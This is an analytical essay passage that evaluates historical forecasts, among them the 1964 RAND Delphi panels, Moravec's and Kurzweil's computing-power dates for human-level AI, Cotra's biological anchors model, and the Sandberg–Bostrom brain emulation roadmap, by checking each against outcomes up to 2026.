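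Even the easier forecast failed. No machine in 1990 or 2000 could take an unfamiliar IQ test and read both the questions and the diagrams. General-purpose programs that can do so date from the 2020s, so a forecast made 26 years ahead was off by at least thirty years. It is harder to tell whether any of these programs truly scores above 150, because test-makers set IQ scores by comparing people with other people, and a program's training text may have included the questions of a published test.

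### Forecasts and outcomes

| Event | Median date | Quartile range | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 | At least 30 years late |
| Direct brain-computer link that extends intelligence (science panel) | 2020 | 1990 to "never" | Not achieved |
| The same link (automation panel) | 2010 | 1985 to 2600 | Not achieved |
| Permanent lunar base, ten people | 1984 or earlier | On a chart only | None, at least 42 years late |
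| Crewed Mars landing and return | Between 1984 and 1990 | On a chart only | None, at least 36 years late |
| Propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | 1980 to 2020 | None, at least 36 years late |

The dates for the lunar base and the Mars landing come from Gordon and Helmer's summaries of the world they pictured in 1984 and 2000. The lunar base is in the 1984 summary, and the Mars landing is only in the 2000 one. They also listed the space events in order of median date, with the Mars landing before the lunar propellant, so the landing's median cannot be later than 1990.

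The space panel did well on projects already under way. It expected a global system of communications satellites in 1968, with a quartile range of 1967 to 1970, and the Intelsat consortium completed one in 1969. Gordon and Helmer attributed the narrow ranges for such events to the timetables that the space specialists expected to keep. For events beyond those timetables, the panel's dates depended on governments continuing to fund one large project after another, which they did not do after Apollo. In July 1989, President George H. W. Bush was still proposing to go back to the Moon in "the new century", and to Mars after that, in a speech included in NASA's *Space Resources* (1992).

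In the fourth round, everyone on the space panel read a minority's opinion that nobody would make propellant on the Moon for at least fifty years, if ever, because sending the machinery would cost too much. The minority has been right so far. The method's designers intended anonymity and feedback to bring good arguments to the whole panel, and that happened here, but the final median was still 1990.

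None of these forecasts is about permanent settlement in space, since a base for ten people could be run by crews who return home. A lunar colony with scheduled commercial traffic appears only in Gordon and Helmer's description of 2100, which they presented as what thoughtful people found conceivable, without claiming that the panel agreed. No panel forecast a date for mind uploading either. The closest item was education by recording information directly on the brain, for which the science panel gave a median date of 2600 and an upper quartile of "never". Sixty years later, implanted electrodes let some paralysed people type or move a cursor, but they restore a lost ability, whereas the panels had been asked about extending a person's intelligence.

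RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), lists artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translators among the many forecasts that came true, and the control of gravity among the misses. This scoring is lenient because it ignores the dates. Gordon and Helmer's description of 1984 included translating machines that improved communication around the world, but translation good enough for that came decades later. The science panel expected controlled fusion power in 1986, and no fusion plant supplies the grid yet.

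The population panel, by contrast, underestimated growth. It expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, a billion too few. As Bauman points out, the population had almost reached eight billion by 2020, a level the panel forecast for 2100. Extending the past growth curve would have given a higher figure. The panel expected people to take up birth control quickly enough to slow growth, so it too may have expected change sooner than it came.

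### How the spread grew with the horizon

Gordon and Helmer compared the answers across panels and found that when they repeated a question, the quartile range typically shrank to about five-eighths of its previous width. It shrank most on the science panel, to 0.60, and least on the automation panel, to 0.73.

The range was also wider for events further in the future. When the median date was x years away, the middle half of the final answers ran on average from about 2x/3 to 5x/3 years away, a width of about x years. For events that the experts expected by 2000, the median 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far off as the median 50% date, and the ratio was mostly between 1.6 and 2.0.

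The median date for a machine that passes IQ tests was 1990, 26 years after 1964. The rule for the range gives 17 to 43 years ahead, or 1981 to 2007. The panel's actual range, 1984 to 2000, was ten years narrower. The propellant forecast had the same median, but its range of 1980 to 2020 was fourteen years wider than the rule gives. Multiplying 26 by 1.8 puts the 90% date about 47 years ahead, so a typical panel would have given either event a 90% chance of happening by about 2011.

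A wide range means that the experts disagreed with each other, while a distant 90% date means that each expert doubted his or her own estimate. A panel can have either kind of uncertainty without the other. For example, its members can all give the same date and all be unsure of it.

The ratio of 1.8 suggests that the experts were quite confident. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, and a 50% chance of happening within 26 years, it takes 86 years to reach a 90% chance, because the ratio of the two waiting times is log 0.1 / log 0.5, or about 3.3. The 90% date would then be 2050 instead of 2011. The experts instead treated the event as a project that might overrun but would probably be finished within twice the expected time.

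That was too confident for the Moon. Applying the typical ratio to a lunar base with a median of 1984 gives 90% confidence by 2000. By late 2026, the wait for the base had lasted more than three times the 20 years implied by the median, and the wait for lunar propellant had lasted 2.4 times its original horizon. These two events are weak evidence about the panels' calibration in general, especially because the same decline in spending delayed both.

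### Whether agreement meant accuracy

Readers soon mistook the median dates for a consensus. Time's *The Futurists* (1966) reported that 82 scientists had "agreed" on a permanent lunar base long before 2000 and a landing on Mars by 2000. The 82 were the members of all six panels, including a dozen economists and five writers. Only 18 people returned the final questionnaire on space, and about half of them gave dates later than the median.

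On the IQ question, agreement seems to have made the forecast worse. If a language model from 2023 or 2024 counts as the machine described, the third-round range of 1985 to 2025 contained the right date, but the fourth-round range did not. The range for lunar propellant also ended too early, in 2020. The experts continued to disagree widely about the brain-computer link, and their ranges for it have not yet been proved wrong. They deserve little credit for that, since a range that extends to "never" cannot turn out to be too early. Still, a planner could have correctly concluded from those ranges that the experts did not know when or whether the link would be built.

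A panel might converge for reasons other than learning. Gordon and Helmer described the feedback as a "milder form of anonymous social pressure". The third questionnaire required written reasons only from experts with unusually early or late dates, so a busy expert could avoid the work by moving towards the middle. The shrinkage to five-eighths also comes from a favourable sample, because Gordon and Helmer had dropped some questions on which the first answers diverged widely. They said they could not guess whether those answers would have converged.

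Gordon and Helmer acknowledged other weaknesses. Many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and some asked for the date of a change that was bound to be gradual. Panel members answered questions outside their specialities, and volunteers from other panels joined in, which diluted the answers of those who knew most. One participant complained that he would rather have a single expert's opinion. Gordon and Helmer thought the remedy was to let people rate their own competence on each question. They also wished they had pressed harder for the reasons behind minority views and let the panel criticise them, adding a round if necessary.

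*The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook from OTexts, recommends two or three rounds because experts drop out as the rounds go on. Turnover was already a problem for the RAND panels. On each of the automation and space panels, more than 40% of the members filled in only one questionnaire.

Harold Sackman criticized the method more harshly in *Delphi Critique* (1975). He called the typical result "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and argued that its accuracy was suspect as long as nobody tested the questions empirically. He also cited considerable evidence that panels of laymen and panels of experts usually give indistinguishable answers. If so, the method had a problem beyond its feedback, because the reason for asking experts was that they knew something about the dates that other people did not.

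A later RAND experiment gives some evidence that agreement within a group can indicate accuracy. Researchers put 40 short-range prediction questions to groups of college students in two rounds, and the spread of a group's answers was a better guide to its accuracy than it had been for factual questions from an almanac. But the researchers could check most of those predictions soon afterwards. A group may well share useful information about next year but have very little about thirty years ahead, in which case its agreement on the distant date comes from shared assumptions.

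*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) is the most direct test of an actual Delphi forecast. It asked people who had contributed to a Delphi study in 1969 to review their own predictions. The forecasts looked over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. This is a single study, done after only eight years, when only the predictions for early dates could be checked.

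Better evidence is scarce. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied a review of the method in a forecasting journal, noted that there were few validation studies and that these often left out the survey conditions, so nobody could tell which features of a Delphi make it accurate. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that a search for systematic checks on large collections of long-range forecasts found only a few, all with serious limitations. One was a 2011 study by the psychologists Parenté and Anderson-Parenté.

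Enthusiasm for such studies had begun to cool by 1977, when *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* defended them. It argues that forecasts are often unavoidably inaccurate, and that planners should value them for separating the uncertainty nobody can remove from the uncertainty that better information would remove. By that standard, the brain-computer forecast was reasonable, because its range was enormous. The IQ forecast fails even by that standard, because its last round gave a sixteen-year range when the real uncertainty was much larger. Gordon (1989) wrote that if anyone had asked him in 1963 what the new field would accomplish, he would probably have given a list of half-formed ideas, most of them "naive in retrospect".

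## Dating human-level AI by computing power

The AI founders extrapolated from what a few programs could do, and the RAND panels relied on their members' judgement. Neither had a measurable quantity to project forward. In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec, then John McCarthy's student at Stanford, proposed using the amount of computing that a given sum of money buys. He expected human-level AI once affordable computers could match the computing power of a brain.

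This is the hardware-parity method. It has three premises:

- The brain's work is equivalent to C computer operations a second.
- The price of computing halves every T years.
- Software with human abilities arrives soon after the hardware.

The brain estimate and the halving time give a date for the hardware:

years to parity = T × log₂(C needed / C affordable now)

The logarithm is the number of times computing power must double to close the gap. The date for AI is then derived from the hardware date using the premise about software.

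### A worked forecast

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of that, but he doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million machine to making one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their computers cost about $1,000.

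Personal computers provided a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, according to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a summary on Moravec's university web page. If such a machine counts as the $1,000 computer, the gap was a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. Moravec estimated that computing power doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. Doubling every year would close the gap in about 20 years, around 2017. Moravec himself predicted "before 2030", which fits a doubling time of 18 months better.

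The table repeats the calculation for three brain estimates, starting from 100 MIPS in 1997.

| Brain's work, operations a second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec's figure) | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |

The forecast date is less sensitive to errors in C, the brain's computing power, than to errors in T, the doubling time. A hundredfold change in C adds or removes 6.6 doublings, which moves the date by 7 to 13 years. An error in T changes the whole wait in proportion, so a 20-year wait becomes 40 if the doubling time is two years instead of one.

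### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's doctoral work was on a vehicle that steered by television camera, and his program needed several minutes to process each image. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) attributed the delay to his computer, a PDP-10. He estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations on a million-point image every second, while the PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. A second estimate, based on 40 billion neurons each able to switch a thousand times a second, also found the computer too slow by a factor of about a million. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars would buy a human-equivalent computer by about 1986.

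Moravec's forecast was wrong partly because his starting price was too low. He believed that $1,000 already bought a machine only somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS, but his 1998 paper dates that price to 1990. A million dollars in 1990 therefore bought about 1,000 MIPS, roughly a thousandth of what he had expected four years earlier.

For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec started again from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A million fibres connect the retina to the brain, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

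Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that he first did this by counting neurons and got 10¹³ operations a second. In the 1990s he switched to volume because the brain's neurons tend to be larger than the retina's. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give a ratio of only 1,000 and a total of 10¹². The same retina measurement therefore gives totals that differ by a factor of 100, depending on whether it is scaled by volume or by these neuron counts.

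His dates also changed. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of Apollo could produce the hardware in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he expected it to take about 20 years if people worked as hard as the weapons laboratories did. Nobody made either effort, so both forecasts are untested. By the mid-1980s he had stopped counting on a special project. He extrapolated the falling price of computers instead, and predicted a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030.

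### Kurzweil and Vinge

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. Yet Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023, earlier than Moravec's deadline for the lower figure.

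The difference lies in T. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years to one. He thought it would continue to shrink, because each generation of technology helps engineers build the next. His formula implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. Kurzweil's and Moravec's trends are not independent evidence, since Kurzweil's chart *Exponential Growth of Computing* lists Moravec's data among its sources.

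Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, about six years after he expected the hardware to be ready. He allowed those years for developing the software, which he hoped to do mainly by scanning the brain in detail and copying its design. He wrote that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would be able to scan the brain from inside.

According to *Technological singularity*, an archived encyclopaedia article, Ray Kurzweil expected the singularity around 2045. By this he meant technological change so fast and deep that it would rupture human history. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) explains the date. Kurzweil calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, about as many as all human brains perform. A trillion dollars spent on such computers each year would add a billion times that capacity. But he conceded that the curve has no mathematical break, so 2045 is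 a threshold he chose.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had earlier made a looser forecast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He relied largely on the hardware trend but gave no formula, and he allowed for several routes, including computer networks, close links between people and machines, and improvements to human biology.

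Vinge also reported on a 1992 workshop where specialists disagreed widely about the brain's computing power. A minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most accepted Moravec's view that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the brain could be ten billion times more powerful than those computers. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the two minority views imply parity in 2007 and 2042. Vinge thought that if the pessimists were right there might be no singularity, because hardware would stop improving once its design became too complex to automate.

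### How much computing the brain does

Kurzweil argued that even large errors in C shift the date by relatively few years. That is fair for an error of a factor of a hundred, but not for the workshop's extreme estimates, which give dates 35 years apart.

The estimates differ because Kurzweil counts every connection as if the machine must reproduce all its activity, while Moravec counts only the computing power a very efficient program would need to produce the same results. Moravec's figure allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate one. It is enough only if a program can replace groups of about a thousand neurons, as a vision program replaces parts of the retina. Nobody knew whether the parts of the brain that plan or use language allow such shortcuts.

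Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 million MIPS, in two ways. First, he calculated that IBM's Deep Blue played chess with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took the near-equality of the two players as support. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible. Second, he compared memory. Computers usually have about a megabyte for each MIPS, and the brain's 100 trillion synapses would hold 100 million megabytes at one byte each, which fits his estimate. However, the figure of one byte per synapse was also a guess.

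Later work has narrowed the range only a little. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, but he did not rule out that it could take a million times more.

### What happened to computing prices

Moravec's price forecast has held up well. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1997 money. By the company's figures, it performs about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second at ordinary precision, just above Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴. A millionfold gain in 28 years means a doubling time of about 17 months. However, the price doesn't include the computer the card needs, and the card reaches that speed only when it does the same operation on many numbers at once. Neural networks can run this way, but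 many other programs run far more slowly.

Kurzweil's figure for 2023 was too high. The same card, two years later, falls short of 2 × 10¹⁶ by a factor of about 190. NVIDIA advertises a much higher speed for very low-precision arithmetic that skips zeros, but that is still only about a sixth of what he needed. The doubling time did not keep shrinking. His forecast for supercomputers was closer. He expected them to reach the brain's capacity by 2010, and they reached it in 2012.

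In 1988 Moravec also forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10¹³ operations a second before 2010. By 2004 Virginia Tech had built a machine that fast for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. Judged only on hardware, his record since the 1980s is good.

### Whether software follows hardware

McCarthy disagreed with his student from the start, arguing that existing computers were powerful enough and that only the conceptual breakthroughs were missing. If he was right, faster machines would not bring human-level AI any sooner. Kurzweil accepted part of this objection, calling the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". Vinge expected many false starts in writing the software, so he thought AI would come only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

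Moravec replied that computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but those AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS. The number of research groups grew and their budgets shrank, so they moved from machines costing $10 million to workstations costing $10,000. He argued that the founders' forecasts failed partly because their successors spent thirty years using computers with the power of an insect's brain. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across country.

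Vision fits this account especially well. A program could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow a patch of grey at 10 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Moravec compared the problem to flight. An inventor with a weak engine needs almost perfect wings, but a powerful engine can lift even a crude aircraft, which its builder can then improve by experiment.

This is good evidence that slow computers held AI back, but weaker evidence that nothing else did. We can test the second claim against Moravec's own schedule for robots in *The Age of Robots* (1993), which matched each level of hardware to a set of abilities.

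| Dates | MIPS | Comparable animal | What the robots would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Find their way around and do varied chores |
| 2010 to 2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learn on the job |
| 2020 to 2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearse tasks in simulation and imitate people |
| 2030 to 2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reason and understand language |

(The last figure is less than a third of the computing power that the same article gives for a human brain.)

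In *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine article, Moravec predicted that by 2010 person-sized robots with the mental abilities of a lizard would be dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. He expected a robot with human intellect by 2040. The hardware for lizard-level robots arrived early, since he noted in the article that high-end desktop computers had already reached 1,000 MIPS. But the software did not keep pace. In 2010, about a decade after the hardware became available, the robots in people's homes vacuumed floors and did little else.

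Moravec also wrongly expected robots to understand language only after they had learned to handle objects and model the world. Language models were conversing fluently by the early 2020s, before any robot could reliably do general housework. He was right that seeing and moving are harder for machines than reasoning, but he expected that solving the harder problems would also solve the easier ones.

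The success of language models also helps his side, because they depend on large neural networks, which improved greatly as researchers gave them more computing power. But the power that mattered was the power used for training, which his method did not measure. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A machine running at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 16,000 years to do this. Moravec had foreseen that factories would train robots on big computers and copy the results into small ones, but he imagined the big computers as perhaps 1,000 times as powerful. Training GPT-5 in 100 days would take nearly 60,000 times the power of the $1,000 machine he expected to match a brain.

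### Cotra's model of 2020

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, revised the method in her 2020 biological anchors model, which estimates how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not quite the same as human-level AI, though people often treat the two as equivalent. Cotra asked when some company or government would pay for one enormous training run, whereas Moravec had based his date on when a computer matching the brain would cost less than a worker.

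Since nobody knew how much computation training would require, she made several guesses from biology and gave each a weight. One guess, for learning everything an adult knows, was the computation a brain performs in thirty years, which is about 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ a second. Another was the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. For the others, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain and estimated how much training it would need, depending on whether it had to learn tasks that last seconds or years. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations.

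Cotra then forecast how fast spending on training would rise, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount of computing needed. Together these give the growth of effective compute, which is the available computing multiplied by how efficiently it is used. The model's median date was in the early 2050s. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's inputs with later data. It draws on a 2025 report card in which John Crox used Epoch's figures to assess a successor model by Tom Davidson. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computing, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch estimates that it improved by 200% a year, a tripling. Effective compute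 therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold her inputs implied.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She used a lower rate because she expected progress on a narrow benchmark to be faster than progress on the abilities that matter. Later research suggested the opposite, with faster gains at the frontier than on easy, well-studied tasks. She had acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

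A simple calculation shows how much this mattered. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3's training to the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At a constant growth rate, the wait from 2020 would be:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Assumption | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | Cotra's inputs | 22 | 2042 |
| 4.7-fold | Algorithms at the image study's 68% | 18 | 2038 |
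| 8.3-fold | Algorithms at Epoch's 200% | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold | All of Epoch's figures | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's full model gave a later median than the table's first row, partly because spending on computing cannot outgrow the economy for long. The table still shows that most of the error came from the input for algorithms. Correcting that input alone removes nine years, while the remaining errors account for about one. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030.

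Alexander concludes that the approach was mostly sound but that one bad parameter made the forecast wrong. He adds that a date of 2030 for human-level AI matches current opinion. This agreement is weak support for his conclusion, because 2030 has not arrived and current opinion is partly influenced by similar models.

The critics disagree about what went wrong. The writer Nostalgebraist complained early on that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, including one about algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model overconfident because it treated important growth rates as fixed numbers. It gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected the biological guesses altogether and expected some new method to make the calculation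 irrelevant well before 2050.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* sides with Yudkowsky. It argues that averaging several estimates reduces error only if each is a reasonable attempt at the answer, and that the evolutionary estimate mostly counts computation by nematode worms, which has little to do with how human intelligence developed. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest guesses cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the result. This supports the forecast date but not the averaging procedure, because including bad estimates doesn't improve an average when their errors merely offset each other.

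The same essay makes a better objection, that the 2020 forecasting model did not count gains from letting AI models compute for longer before answering. Developers have improved models this way since 2024. GPT-5 used about two and a half times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Training compute had therefore become a poorer guide to what models could do. A commenter on the essay replies that the gain was worth about two years of progress and cannot continue for long, because a model that computes long enough costs more than a person. Even if the commenter is right, the forecasting model left out a change large enough to matter to a forecast of 2030 or 2040.

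### Which dates have passed

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Human-equivalent computing for $1 million | About 1986 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second for $10 million | Before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000 | Before 2030 | Roughly met in 2025 |
| Moravec, late 1990s | General-purpose robots with a lizard's abilities | 2010 | Missed |
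| Moravec, late 1990s | Robot with human intellect | 2040 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 | About 2023 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Early 2050s | Open |

Most of the forecast dates that have passed were for hardware. Under the strict definition of human-level AI, the important forecasts about minds are still undecided. The next few years will show whether Vinge's window and Kurzweil's 2029 date were right. Cotra's median, unlike the others, now looks more likely to prove too late than too early.

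If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have named the right year three decades ahead, a remarkable result compared with the founders' forecasts. But it will have arrived by a different route from the one he predicted. His reasoning required a $1,000 computer with the brain's capacity in 2023, which did not exist, and software copied from detailed brain scans, which nobody used to build the leading models. Those models run in data centres that serve millions of people at once, so the price of enough computing to match one brain hardly constrained them.

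Vinge would also deserve some credit, though his window was 25 years wide. A tally of the method's successes should also include its failures, among them Moravec's 1976 forecast, which used the same reasoning and missed by decades. Reasonable values of C and T produce dates anywhere from 2010 to 2050, so it would be surprising if none came close.

A nearly correct date would still support Moravec and Kurzweil's view that computing power is a main limit on AI. They held this view when McCarthy thought a PDP-10 was enough, and the history of neural networks since 2012 favours it. The date would be much weaker evidence about whether the brain performs 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ operations a second, because the machines that reached human level would have used most of their computing for training, which neither man's formula included.

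## Dating mind uploading

Uploading a mind also requires a computer that can do a brain's work, so the price of computing affects its date too. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides the task into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a working model, and running the model. The technology for the first two steps must also be ready before a mind can be uploaded.

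To scan a brain, researchers would preserve it, slice it and take images fine enough to follow nerve fibres 50 nanometres thick. Software would then have to trace each cell through the images and find its synapses, or connections to other cells. It would be harder to work out from a cell's structure when it fires, how strongly it drives its neighbours, and how its connections change with learning. Running the model would take a large enough computer, plus a simulated body and surroundings to supply the brain with input.

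An upload can't happen before the slowest of the three:

upload date = max(scanning date, modelling date, computing date)

Because uploading requires all three steps, forecasters can easily name a date that is too early. If each step independently has a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight. Computing is also the only step with a century of price data to extrapolate, so forecasters have tended to estimate when computing will be ready and treat that as the date for uploading.

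### Moravec, Hanson and Kurzweil

*After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, describes uploading as an operation on a patient who stays awake. A robot surgeon rests a hand containing microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The instruments record the chemistry and firing of the top few millimetres of tissue, and the surgeon writes a program that produces the same signals. The patient can press a button to let the program temporarily replace the tissue and check that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes that layer and repeats the process until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer beside the bed.

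Moravec dated only the computer needed for uploading. Extrapolating from a price trend, he expected a sufficiently powerful supercomputer by about 2010 and a personal computer of the same power by about 2030. He gave no date for the robot surgeon that would scan and model the brain. The surgeon has "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture", and he did not expect robots to have humanlike intellect until about 2030, so his order of events implies that the surgeon would come later than that. His hardware dates should therefore not be scored as forecasts of uploading.

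The economist Robin Hanson also gave no date, but in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) he argued that uploads might well arrive before anyone could design a human-level AI. He compared uploading to moving a program onto a new kind of machine. A programmer can do this without knowing how the program works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, an uploader would need to know how small units such as synapses or cells respond to their inputs, but not how billions of them produce thought. Hanson assumed that computers would match the brain's power before these units could be modelled well enough, so modelling them was the bottleneck. He was confident that a good enough model of each unit existed, "though it may be hard to find".

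Hanson's argument holds only if designing intelligence is harder than modelling brain cells. He based this assumption on his impression from nine years of AI research, and he admitted that many AI researchers disagreed. Since then, developers have built programs that converse, write software and prove theorems without copying any brain, while emulating small animals remains difficult. Human-level AI now looks likely to come before uploading, though the order is not settled because people still dispute whether it has arrived.

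Hanson credited many of his ideas to discussions on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. In a June 1999 reply on the list, Yudkowsky (1999) passed on an estimate that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would upload one person in 2040, if progress continued at current rates and no singularity came first. He thought this sounded about right. Hanson expected uploading to come before AI, but Yudkowsky called uploading "an order of magnitude more difficult than writing a mind from scratch" and expected AI at least a decade earlier. One post can't show what the list's members generally believed. The forecast may also end up untested, because it depends on a project that nobody has started.

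In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected the computing power, memory and scanning needed for uploading to be available by the early 2030s, and he called the end of that decade a conservative date for success. He considered the scanner as important as the computer, and he was counting on the tiny scanning robots he had forecast for 2030. No such robots exist yet, with about four years left until that date.

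### The roadmap of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The attendees included Hanson and Ralph Merkle, whose 1989 study of how to analyse a whole brain Hanson had cited. The roadmap is therefore not independent of the 1990s forecasts, but it states its assumptions much more explicitly than they did.

Sandberg and Bostrom's most important assumption is that the brain has a level of detail below which a model can leave things out. Physicists call this scale separation. One computer can emulate another this way, by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its transistors, because small changes in the currents don't alter the logic. If the brain lacks such a level, as a turbulent fluid does, whole brain emulation is not feasible.

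"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain, from a few hundred abstract modules (level 1) to quantum physics (level 11). In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the paper, the consensus was that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

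For each level, the roadmap estimated the number of things to track, the operations needed to update each one, and the number of updates per second. At level 5, for example, the model divides the brain's cells into 10¹⁵ small compartments. Each compartment needs about a thousand operations per update and ten thousand updates a second, for a total of 10²² operations a second. The roadmap then estimated when $1 million would buy that much computing. Computing power per dollar had grown tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

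| Level | What the model tracks | Operations a second | Affordable, fast trend | Affordable, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within cells | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
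| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Memory was a smaller problem. They expected $1 million to buy enough memory for levels 4 and 5 by 2019 and for level 6 by 2029. They thought simulating a body and its surroundings would add little to the cost.

As in the hardware-parity method, the forecast date depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. A tenfold error in estimating the brain's requirements moves the date by four to six years, while the choice of trend moves the date for level 5 by 35 years. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulations should be possible before mid-century, with simple mammals one to two decades earlier. On the slow trend, however, their figures support the mid-century date only for a project with a budget of $1 billion, which could afford level 5 in 2049, 19 years earlier than a project with $1 million.

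Computing prices have since fallen at a rate between the two trends. A million dollars' worth of NVIDIA's 2025 graphics cards can perform about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at ordinary precision. The fast trend implied that a million dollars would buy this much computing by 2014, and the slow trend implied 2034. Level 4 was therefore not affordable in 2019. It became affordable several years later, and only if one counts the least precise arithmetic that such chips offer.

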